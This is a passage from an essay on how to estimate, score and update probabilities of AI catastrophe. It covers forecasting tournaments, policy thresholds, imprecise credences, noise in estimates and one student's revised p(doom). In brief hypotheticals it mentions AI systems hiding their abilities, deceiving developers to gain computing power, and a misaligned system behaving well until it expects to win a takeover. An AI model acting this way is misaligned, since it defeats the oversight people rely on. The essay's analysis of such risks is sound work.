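Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalise people who overestimate rare events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.01² = 0.0001, and a forecast of one in a million scores almost 0. A single 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and either is far larger than the difference between those two scores. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises forecasters much more than the Brier score does when something they called nearly impossible happens, but it too adds only a small penalty for an unnecessary 1%.

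To show how much this matters, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except when it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. F is the better forecaster, but they find that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

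The calculation compares F's average advantage with the random variation in the scores. If G's floor is *ε*, F gains about *ε*²/4 per forecast on the logarithmic score and *ε*³/3 on the Brier score. With a floor of 1%, that is 0.000025 and 0.00000033. The variance of a single score is 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed from each person is then

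*N* = 2 × 1.645² × variance ÷ advantage²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. This gives about 2 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower because they kept only the powers of *ε*, which are 1/*ε*⁴ and 1/*ε*⁶, and left out the constants. On their own assumptions, the problem is worse than they claimed.

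However, those enormous numbers come mainly from giving F and G different questions. Most of the variation in their scores then comes from which of their events happened to occur. If both answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do, they get identical scores on the 99% of questions where the true probability is at least 1%, so that variation cancels out.

| Forecasts needed from each person | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
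|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's order of magnitude | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000 to 140,000 | 80,000 to 100,000 |

The last row gives ranges because the result depends on a few rare events, for which the formula is only approximate. The higher figures allow for that imprecision.

An organiser could do better still by asking only about events to which F gives less than 1%. About 1,400 such questions would be enough. Around 7 of the events would happen, while G's forecasts imply 14. Larger errors are easier to catch. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that.

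Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call such overestimates empirically undetectable. But they are right that ordinary track records don't reveal them, since tournaments rarely include hundreds of questions about very unlikely events. Distinguishing a forecaster who says one in 10,000 from one who correctly says one in a million would still take about 30,000 questions. And a test made of questions about lightning strikes and dam failures would show who is good at judging those risks, but not whether the same people are good at judging AI, which is the reference class problem again. The argument against using forecasts of AI extinction therefore depends much more on that problem than on how many questions are needed to score forecasters.

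They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. These are good reasons to be cautious about any survey of volunteers.

They also give a less convincing reason. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on someone who gives 0% to an event that happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will report the high end of a range to be safe. But they add in a note that the score rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right should report about 0.5%. That is fifty times the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because the arithmetic mean is the right average to use for a bet.

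### Numbers implied by decisions

Gold wants people in the AI industry to keep warning the public but stop giving percentages, because listeners assume that a senior researcher's percentage is based on data. Many listeners probably do assume this. But without a number, "a serious risk" could mean one in a thousand or one in two, and the XPT's experts and superforecasters could have signed the same statement without discovering that they disagreed. Numbers also made it possible to trace most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith to two premises, which didn't require either of them to believe that his figures were accurate.

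The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government has to decide anyway, and every decision implies something about the risk. Suppose a measure removes some fraction of the risk at some cost, and that we express the cost as a share of what the catastrophe would destroy. The measure is worthwhile if the risk times the fraction removed is greater than the cost. Here are three invented measures:

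| Measure | Cost | Fraction of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety tests for new models | 0.001% | 5% | 0.02% |
| Licences for training the largest models | 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% |
| A long pause in AI development | 3% | 30% | 10% |

A government that accepts these costs and effects but rejects licences is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%, even if no official mentions a probability. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 20% agree about the tests and the licences. They have to settle their disagreement about the risk only if somebody proposes the pause.

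Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that people treat p(doom) as a rough guide when someone challenges it and as a serious number when they calculate what to spend. It argues that if the number is only a rough guide, they should stop using it in calculations. But a rough number can go into a calculation as long as the person checks whether the answer changes across the whole range they find plausible. For the tests, any figure above 0.02% gives the same answer. The objection does apply to someone who uses an estimate of 12% to justify a pause that would not be worthwhile at 8%.

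The XPT shows that people with very different estimates can have similar priorities. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. In the later of two surveys, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

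Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the table leaves out legitimacy. An official might reject licences because citizens could reasonably doubt the evidence, whatever the official privately thinks the risk is. This is a valid reason that no threshold captures. But allowing companies to continue also exposes people to a danger that many of them have not accepted, so both choices need to be justified. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk.

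Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected that someone who considers the estimates so unreliable can't be confident of this either. They favour policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader accepted this but thought the policies should also do good if the risk is high, which seems fair.

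A harder problem, raised by another reader, is that AI risk has no baseline that leaves out efforts to reduce it, because companies work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and then estimate how much deflection would help. Both Christiano's and Alexander's figures for AI rise to about 50% if people make little effort to reduce the risk. A policymaker needs to know how far a particular measure would lower the risk, which is the third column of the table, and surveys of p(doom) do not cover that.

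The thresholds also depend on what a catastrophe would destroy. If the loss includes everyone who might ever be born, it could easily be a thousand times as large. The same pause would then be worthwhile at a thousandth of the risk, or 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. Two people can therefore disagree about a pause because they value future generations differently, and better forecasts won't settle that disagreement.

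### Irving, Gowers and Harford

In the weeks after Hubinger's post, several well-known people discussed what such numbers are for. On 3 October, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans at about 50%. Irving had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He wrote that he was not claiming precision but wanted to convey that several basic debates about the future and safety of AI are unresolved. He expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he called for a pause in AI development.

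Unresolved debates don't by themselves support an estimate of 50%. Someone who knows nothing about AI might give the same figure just because the question suggests two outcomes. Irving does give other reasons, based on what AI systems could do, what they would want and how people would respond. His case for acting now doesn't depend on the risk being 50%, since with the invented figures above, a pause would be worthwhile at any risk over 10%. But his case does depend on his claim about timing. If researchers could settle the main disputes within a few years and before the danger arrived, waiting for them might be better.

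The mathematician Timothy Gowers began with much more doubt. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he says that he had worried more about climate change and had avoided reading about extinction by AI, partly because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. He nevertheless joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman founded after winning a Fields Medal. He did so because he did not know how worried he should be and, with so much at stake, wanted many people to think about it seriously.

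Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is right only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, in which case he needs to estimate only the change in risk, not the total, and avoids much of the dispute about p(doom). If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of whatever risk there is, the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000 at a risk of 10%, and about 30,000 at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Nobody has better evidence for the size of the reduction than for the size of the risk, but even saving an expected 30,000 lives might justify the work of a few dozen mathematicians.

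The economist Tim Harford was more sceptical of the whole practice. In *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), he recalls that Tetlock made forecasting more honest by requiring a precise question and a deadline, so that anyone could later check the answer. He writes that this method "is not wholly satisfactory" for predicting the death of all humans, since nobody would be left to check. He also points out that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had little success applying Newton's ideas to the economy, but did well by advertising the forecasts that came true.

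Harford gives the example of a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still not have helped the company, because the planners had not considered that the power would go into laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from an estimate of total existential risk from AI whether to prepare for AI takeover or for coups.

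He also describes a possible way around the missing track record. Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of humanity. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses, and may learn something from them about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of the largest disaster at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

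This resembles the way astronomers extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. It could work well for misuse, where an attack that kills a thousand people may use much the same methods as one that kills a million. It is less promising for AI takeover. Small and large asteroids follow the same physics, but a misaligned system may behave well until it expects to win, so a long period without small disasters might be very weak evidence that takeover is unlikely.

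### Ranges in place of single numbers

Perhaps people should give less precise estimates. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can calculate the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where one can't. Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, replied that a person can always state some degree of belief, so the distinction disappears. Cosmos Institute sides with Knight and concludes that a personal probability of human extinction carries no information about the world. That goes too far. Cosmos Institute itself implies that some estimates are better than others when it criticises the investor Marc Andreessen for putting the risk at 0%. It argues that nobody can rule out something whose conditions have never been tested.

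A middle position is to hold an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities with none favoured over the others. Suppose you have tossed one coin ten thousand times, with equal numbers of heads and tails, and have never tossed a second coin, which is bent. You might say 50% for heads in both cases, even though you have much more evidence about the first coin. With an imprecise credence, you could say 50% for the first and 10% to 90% for the second. Similarly, someone who finds both of the XPT's groups credible might say that the risk of extinction by 2100 is between 0.3% and 15%.

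This person will find it hard to choose among the three measures in the table, because licences and the pause are worthwhile at 15% but not at 0.3%. Only the outside tests are worthwhile at every probability in the range, so a cautious rule of adopting only such measures would leave just the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is close to this rule, but with a range that extends down to a negligible risk, where even the tests are not worthwhile unless they bring some other benefit, such as catching ordinary faults.

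The opposite rule is to prepare for the worst probability in the range, which means adopting all three. But the decision then depends only on the upper end of the range, which is the figure people have least reason to trust. The pause also has a worst case, since it might let less careful developers in another country take the lead. Someone who looks only at worst cases may therefore be unable to accept either pausing or not pausing.

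One could also compromise by giving the upper end a quarter of the weight and the lower end three quarters. This favours licences and rejects the pause, exactly as a person with a single credence of 4% would, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a precise number. Setting the ends of the range requires similar precision, and someone who can't say whether the risk is 2% or 5% will hardly know whether the range should stop at 15% or 20%.

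A standard objection to imprecise credences is that they can make people turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose your credence that a new model will pass some test is between 20% and 70%. The first bet pays you $60 if it passes and costs you $40 if it fails. The second pays $60 if it fails and costs $40 if it passes. Each bet looks good at one end of your range and bad at the other, so under the cautious rule you would refuse both. Together they would have earned you $20 whatever happened. You can avoid this by considering the two bets together, but a government seldom sees all its future decisions at once.

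Cosmos Institute points out that institutions often act without settling on a probability. They fund several approaches, start with the cheapest reversible steps, and decide in advance how much observable harm would trigger further action. A legislature that can't agree whether the risk is 0.3% or 15% could introduce the tests now and pass a law requiring licences once AI systems have caused a certain amount of damage. This would suit people almost anywhere in that range, provided that smaller disasters come first and leave time to respond. Irving doubts that the warning will come in time, as Soares did in his comments on Carlsmith's report.

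## How much one person's estimate should move

The same person may give a different estimate from one day to the next. When Christiano published his 46% estimate of the probability that the future will be irreversibly ruined, he wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Sometimes his answer changed because he had considered new evidence, but normally it changed because he was putting an imprecise number on what he believed. He asked readers to treat his figures as having "0.5 significant figures".

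Half a significant figure can have a definite meaning. A number with one significant figure is accurate to roughly one part in ten, and one with two figures to one part in a hundred, so half a figure would be accurate to one part in √10, or about 32%. An estimate of 50% that could be wrong by 32% of its own size runs from 34% to 66%, almost exactly the range he described.

### Evidence, thought and noise

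A person's estimate can change because they learn something, for example that a model has deceived its testers. It can also change because they think harder about what they already knew, as when Carlsmith conceded to Soares that two of his scenarios might overlap more than he had allowed. Or the number can change while the belief stays the same, because nothing determines whether a given degree of worry corresponds to 33% or 50%.

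Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, define noise as variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. In their example, forecasters estimate the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads. With no information, the answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. A second forecaster, who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one, also says 50% or 0%, equally often, but these answers have no connection to the outcome. Telling the two forecasters apart takes forecasts of many events with known outcomes, so nobody can measure the noise in estimates of human extinction this way.

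Noise matters a great deal on questions that do get answers. Satopää and colleagues studied a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran for several years and found that training, teamwork and picking out the best forecasters all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. They mention turning a vague hunch into a probability, the step Christiano described, as one likely source of noise.

Language models allow a more direct measurement, because a model can answer the same question repeatedly without new evidence or any memory of its last answer. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models AI Impacts' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, five times each. The median answer was 10%. The reliability of a single answer was 0.54, so nearly half the variation in single answers was noise and the rest reflected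 lasting differences between models or their settings. A typical model's answers scatter by about four percentage points around its own average. People may well be steadier, because they remember what they said yesterday, while language models choose their words partly at random.

Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can think about only part of the evidence at once, and that the part they think about changes from day to day. On a bad day someone thinks of how fast the models are improving, and on a good day they notice how many things would have to go wrong. If so, each estimate is a reasonable response to part of the evidence, and going through the same written list of considerations every time should make the estimates steadier.

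### Updating in odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor.

Suppose a developer finds that its newest model has been hiding its abilities, and that such a discovery is three times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't.

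| Estimate before | Odds before | Odds after | Estimate after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 3 to 49 | 5.8% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 |

The person at 50% moves more than six times as many percentage points as the person at 2%, although they agree completely about what the discovery means. This happens because a large change in the odds is a small change in points when an estimate is near 0% or 100%.

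The same variation in odds also looks smaller when the probability is low. Christiano's range of 33% to 66% is about a fourfold change in odds. Someone who averages 2%, and whose odds also double on bad days and halve on good ones, will give answers between 1% and 3.9%. They will seem much steadier than Christiano, even though their odds vary just as much.

Most news about AI is weak evidence. If a new model's test results are 1.1 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, someone whose estimate is 10% should raise it to 10.9%. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who follows AI news every day is therefore likely to change their estimate too much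 on most days, and too little on the rare day when something important happens.

### Changes a person can see coming

Suppose some event *E* may or may not happen next year. The probability of a catastrophe *C* is then

P(*C*) = P(*E*) × P(*C* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*C* given not *E*).

The two conditional probabilities are the estimates a coherent person will hold after learning whether *E* happened. The right-hand side is the average of these possible future estimates, weighted by the probability of each, and it equals the person's current estimate. Anyone who expects their estimate to be higher on average next year should therefore raise it today.

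In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, Carlsmith applied this to people who grow more worried about AI each time a better model comes out. He imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, would be "scary smart". This person puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. That estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. They can rationally predict that it will probably rise, but the expected change must be zero, as it is here.

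Carlsmith worries that people asked about the risk today will go with their gut and answer 10%, because GPT-6 does not yet seem real to them, then jump to 50% when it arrives. If they had an 80% chance of making that jump, their answer should have been at least 40% all along. He thinks he made this mistake himself. He had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant systems would arrive at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% once they existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that when he was actually facing them.

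The same reasoning limits large increases. If someone at 10% had a 60% chance of later reaching 20%, their average future estimate would be at least 12%, which contradicts the 10%. In general, a coherent person has at most a one in *x* chance of ever seeing their estimate multiply by *x*. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, which Thorstad later called too generous. Someone with that estimate should give at most a one in 10,000 chance that it will ever reach 0.2%. The limit applies in reverse to people who are almost certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99%.

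People waiting for a particular signal can use these limits to check their estimates. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk below one in 1,000 and says that a paper in a leading journal would change that. If the sceptic thinks such a paper is 10% likely to appear within ten years, and would raise their estimate above 1% if it did, their estimate should already be above one in 1,000.

Some people can reasonably expect to become more worried, at least for a while. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile before the waterfall, you will learn whether it exists but not how big it is. You therefore have an 80% chance of becoming more worried, although you expect to survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI will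 probably arrive, and will probably be safe, is in a similar position if evidence about safety comes late. But your estimate should rise only from 8% to 10%. If it jumps to 50% when you learn the waterfall exists, you have either learned something else or misjudged the risk earlier.

The rule also assumes that you trust your future self. A person with a fear of flying knows that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to adopt that view at home. At a public event at Harvard, the average estimate of AI existential risk among 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Someone who expected such an event to raise their estimate by six points should have raised it beforehand if they expected good arguments, or discounted the effect afterwards if they expected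 only good rhetoric.

Learning by thinking follows a similar rule, at least for an ideal reasoner. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Its current estimate is roughly the average of the estimates it expects to reach later. So a predictable rise in someone's estimate isn't justified just because it would come from thinking more about old evidence.

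Changes caused by noise, by contrast, are partly predictable. Someone who says 66% today but averages 50% over the month should expect to give a lower number tomorrow. Because they can predict that fall, 66% was a poor report of their belief, and they should have said something closer to 50%.

### An allowance for changing one's mind

The rule about expected change concerns direction, but there is also a limit on the amount of movement. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure a person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their probability. It is 0.25 at 50%, its highest value, and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a coherent person,

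expected movement = initial uncertainty − expected final uncertainty.

To prove this, let *q* be the person's next estimate, which is *p* on average. The average of *q*² is then *p*² plus the average squared change. Uncertainty after the step is *q* − *q*², so its average is *p* − *p*² minus the average squared change. Each step therefore lowers expected uncertainty by as much as it adds to expected movement, and adding up the steps gives the result.

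We can check this with the two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the estimate falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, the estimate goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. These two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

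Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9). The squares of the changes in their estimate should, on average, add up to that amount by the time they know the answer. Going from 10% to 20% and back adds 0.02, so four and a half such round trips would reach the total.

Even that allows too much movement for most people, because the allowance also has to cover the final step, when the catastrophe happens or the danger passes. Someone at 10% who expects no informative evidence before then has a 90% chance of a final change of 10 points and a 10% chance of one of 90 points. The expected movement from that step is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which uses up the whole allowance and leaves none for earlier changes. A person who thinks, like Irving, that the main disputes will stay unresolved until too late should therefore have a fairly steady estimate. If someone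 expects the coming year's evidence to lower their uncertainty from 0.09 to 0.08, the year's allowance is 0.01, enough for a single change of 10 points.

The squared changes between Christiano's three figures, taken in order, add up to 0.16² + 0.33² = 0.135. For someone at 50%, the expected lifetime total is 0.25, so more than half of it would have come in two days. He attributes most of the variation to the numbers he puts on his beliefs, so it doesn't make the beliefs themselves incoherent.

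### One path and many

Exceeding the allowance once is weak evidence of a mistake, because the allowance is an average. In the coin example, the forecaster exceeds it half the time without making an error. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a coherent person who starts at 10% and eventually learns the answer, there is at most a 5% chance that total movement exceeds about 1.64. Reaching that would take 82 round trips between 10% and 20%. The true cutoff is probably lower, because their proof allows for the worst possible pattern of evidence, but a few swings are still very weak evidence of a mistake.

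Moving very little is even weaker evidence of whether someone is updating correctly. If each quiet day is slightly reassuring, a coherent person might go from 50% to zero in a thousand equal steps, and the squared changes would sum to only 0.00025. A commentator whose estimate has hardly changed in years may have been ignoring the evidence, or may not have seen any that was strong.

Over many questions, luck averages out, so a consistent excess of movement becomes hard to attribute to chance. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their standard statistical test only when total movement is at least 3. A coherent person whose estimates each started at 10% would need about 33 resolved questions to reach that. They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty could justify. People who moved too much in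 the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too. Among those who reported most often, the correlation between the two halves was 0.71, so excess movement looks like a lasting personal trait. Prices on a large sports-betting exchange showed an excess of only about 5%.

These results suggest that a record of forecasts on dozens of ordinary questions could show whether someone who estimates AI risk overreacts, which nobody can tell from that person's changing p(doom) alone. A tendency to overreact might not carry over fully to AI, where evidence is harder to interpret.

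Noise could account for some of the excess. If each report contains independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, the noise adds 2*σ*² to expected movement from one report to the next. For someone at 10% whose noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, that is 0.0018 each time. If they report monthly, noise alone will produce the whole 0.09 in just over four years. To explain the geopolitical forecasters' excess by noise alone, Augenblick and Rabin needed a standard deviation of 13 points at a belief of 50%, which they thought implausibly large. But 33%, 50% and 66% have a standard deviation of about that size, so this much noise may be normal when people estimate the chance that humanity will end, even if it seems implausible for questions about elections and treaties.

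### Averaging, ranges and written commitments

One remedy is to make the estimate on several days and average the results. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) uses nearly 1.2 million guesses that visitors to a Dutch casino chain made about the number of objects in a large container. Averaging a person's first two guesses reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% when the person made both at once, and by about 30% when they made them more than five weeks apart. An earlier replication of a laboratory experiment found no such benefit from waiting, so the evidence on delay is mixed.

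But the gain from averaging your own guesses is limited. Combining five or even ten guesses from one person gave a less accurate estimate, on average, than combining one guess each from two people chosen at random. Averaging your own guesses removes noise but leaves your personal bias, and in the casino data, bias varied about twice as much between people as noise did within them. For AI risk, the bias might come from having friends who all worry about it, or friends who all find it ridiculous.

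In Kauk's results, averaging five answers raised reliability from 0.54 to 0.85. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the steadier average may mostly reflect what people had already published.

Averaging also fails if the second answer repeats the first. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. After practice with feedback, people were much more accurate and gave nearly the same answer every time, and averaging their own answers no longer helped. People who often state their p(doom) may also repeat the same answer, but from memory and without feedback to make it accurate. For averaging to help, they would need to set the old number aside and work through the arguments again.

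Consulting other people is better where possible. However, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that for geopolitical forecasts, simple averaging across people also works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging therefore does little about a bias that everyone in the group shares.

A second remedy is to report a range. One reader suggested to Christiano that if his answers usually fell between 33% and 66%, he could publish their average along with that range. The range would show people which changes to ignore, though it wouldn't remove any noise. With a standard deviation of 13 points, two reports from the same person would have to differ by about 36 points before the chance of noise alone producing such a large gap fell below 5%. If each report were the average of five independent estimates, 16 points would be enough. Rounding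 to "about half" or "fairly unlikely" is a worse solution, because it discards information and still doesn't show how steady the estimate is.

The range for noise in an estimate is separate from the error bar for how much further study would change it. Someone could give almost the same answer every day and still expect one experiment to double or halve it. Reporting both is best, since noise is no reason to wait for more evidence.

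The most useful remedy is to write down in advance what would change one's mind, and by how much. Suppose someone at 10% thinks there is a 25% chance that within two years an AI system in ordinary use will deceive its developers in order to gain computing power. They write that they would move to 22% if this happens and to 6% if it doesn't. The plan is coherent, because 0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%. It implies a Bayes factor of about 2.5 for the deception, which other people can dispute now, before anyone has a stake in the answer. The expected movement is 0.25 × 0.12² + 0.75 × 0.04² = 0.0048, about a twentieth of the total allowance. Its square root gives a typical change over the two years of about 7 points.

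If the deception happens and this person's estimate is then 50%, the note shows that something besides the deception has changed. They may have received other evidence, or they may have failed to imagine how the event would feel. The note can't cover unforeseen evidence, and its numbers are noisy too. They also shouldn't treat it as binding. Carlsmith, who more than doubled his own 5% estimate, thinks it may simply have been wrong. If so, the right response is to say "oops" and move to the better number, however unlikely the old estimate made such a change, because moving less to stay consistent with a mistaken estimate means staying wrong for longer.

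### Why shares can move more or less than the total

Christiano's breakdown by source varies from day to day, as his total does, but either can change without the other. Suppose someone gives AI takeover 6% and all other sources 4%. They might double both on a gloomy day and halve both on a cheerful one. Their total would then range from 5% to 20%, while takeover's share stayed at 60%. Evidence about how soon very capable AI will arrive can have a similar effect, because it raises or lowers several risks at once.

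Now suppose the same person is confident that the total is 10% but unsure how to divide it. They might give takeover 6% on Monday, 3% on Tuesday and 8% on Wednesday, and assign the rest to other sources. Takeover's share of the total then goes from 60% to 30% to 80%. Estimates are likely to shift like this when categories overlap, as they do for a coup carried out with misaligned AI. Kauk also asked the models for the most likely main cause of a catastrophe. Most answers were loss of control, but in 28% of the combinations of model and setting, the five runs did not all produce the same answer.

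Evidence can also change the total and the shares together. In the earlier example, a person who thought alignment equally likely to be hard or easy put the total risk from takeover and power grabs at 31%, with takeover making up 68% of it. Learning that alignment is hard would raise the total to 45% and takeover's share to 89%, while learning that it is easy would lower them to 17% and 12%.

The total follows the rule, since the average of 45% and 17% is 31%. But the two shares average only about 50%, so this person should expect takeover's share to fall by about 17 points on average when they learn the answer, even though they have made no mistake. Their current share gives more weight to the world in which alignment is hard, because more of the risk is there, but the two worlds are equally likely.

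A coherent person can therefore expect a source's share of the risk to change in a known direction, but can't expect this of its probability. To check whether someone's breakdown moves too much, one should add up the uncertainty and the movement across the probabilities of takeover, a power grab and no catastrophe. In this example, the summed uncertainty falls from 0.470 to an average of 0.412, and the squared changes add up to the difference, 0.058.

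## How estimates have changed as evidence came in

Few people publish enough of their reasoning for others to see why their estimates changed. Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, is an exception. In posts from June 2025 and August 2026, he went through a list of eleven claims that contradict the case for AI doom, compiled by the podcaster Liron Shapira, and judged how likely they were to be true. His estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% between the two posts, a sixfold increase in the odds, and most of the increase did not come from anything AI systems had done.

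### How Robins got from 3% to 17%

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) gave a 15% chance that AI able to outperform humans at all significant cognitive tasks will not arrive by 2040. He gave a 30% chance that greater intelligence brings moral goodness, a 20% chance that people would notice a misaligned system and stop it in time, and a 20% chance that researchers can align superintelligence. Together with his other answers, these implied a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. He then reduced this to 2.76% by multiplying it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had all failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters put the risk very low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials did not act as if they were in danger.

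He later revised the post, last updating it eleven days after publication, and changed the figure in the title to 3.38%. The three factors multiply to 0.09, and 3.38% divided by 0.09 is about 37.5%, so the figure before correction must have risen from 30.6% to 37.5%. Robins gave the likely reason in a debate that Shapira published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. He had just read an Anthropic paper on agentic misalignment, in which AI agents act against the people they work for, and had cut his estimate of the chance that AI will be aligned without special effort from 40% to 15%, which is about enough to account for the rise.

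The correction had several faults. Robins multiplied the probability by his Bayes factor of 0.09, when he should have multiplied the odds, which would have lowered 37.5% to 5.1%. One reader noticed that his method could never give an answer above 9%, however strong the case for doom. Shapira objected to the factor for failed predictions, because humanity would have an unbroken record of survival even if extinction were two years away, and Robins agreed. Another reader pointed out that the 0.12% Robins attributed to superforecasters came from a study that deliberately recruited forecasters sceptical of AI risk.

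By the end of the debate, Robins had weakened the factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which took him to about 8%. During that hour, Shapira had told him about a group of top forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32%, and had read out former security officials' praise for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but no AI system had done anything new. Robins said his gut feeling was still about 5%. He had also given 95% error bars of roughly 0.1% to 80% or 90%, so almost any later estimate would have fallen within them.

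Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, starts again from 3.38%, not from 8%. His uncorrected estimate had risen to 42.2%. He dropped two of the three factors and replaced the one for superforecasters with a weighted average. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, and he gave it 60% of the weight, so 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%. Making his changes one at a time gives these figures:

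| Change | Estimate after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point, 2025 | 3.4% |
| Drop the factor for failed predictions of doom | 4.5% |
| Drop the factor for developers and officials | 7.5% |
| Replace the factor for superforecasters with a 60% weight | 15.5% |
| Raise the uncorrected estimate from 37.5% to 42.2% | 17.4% |

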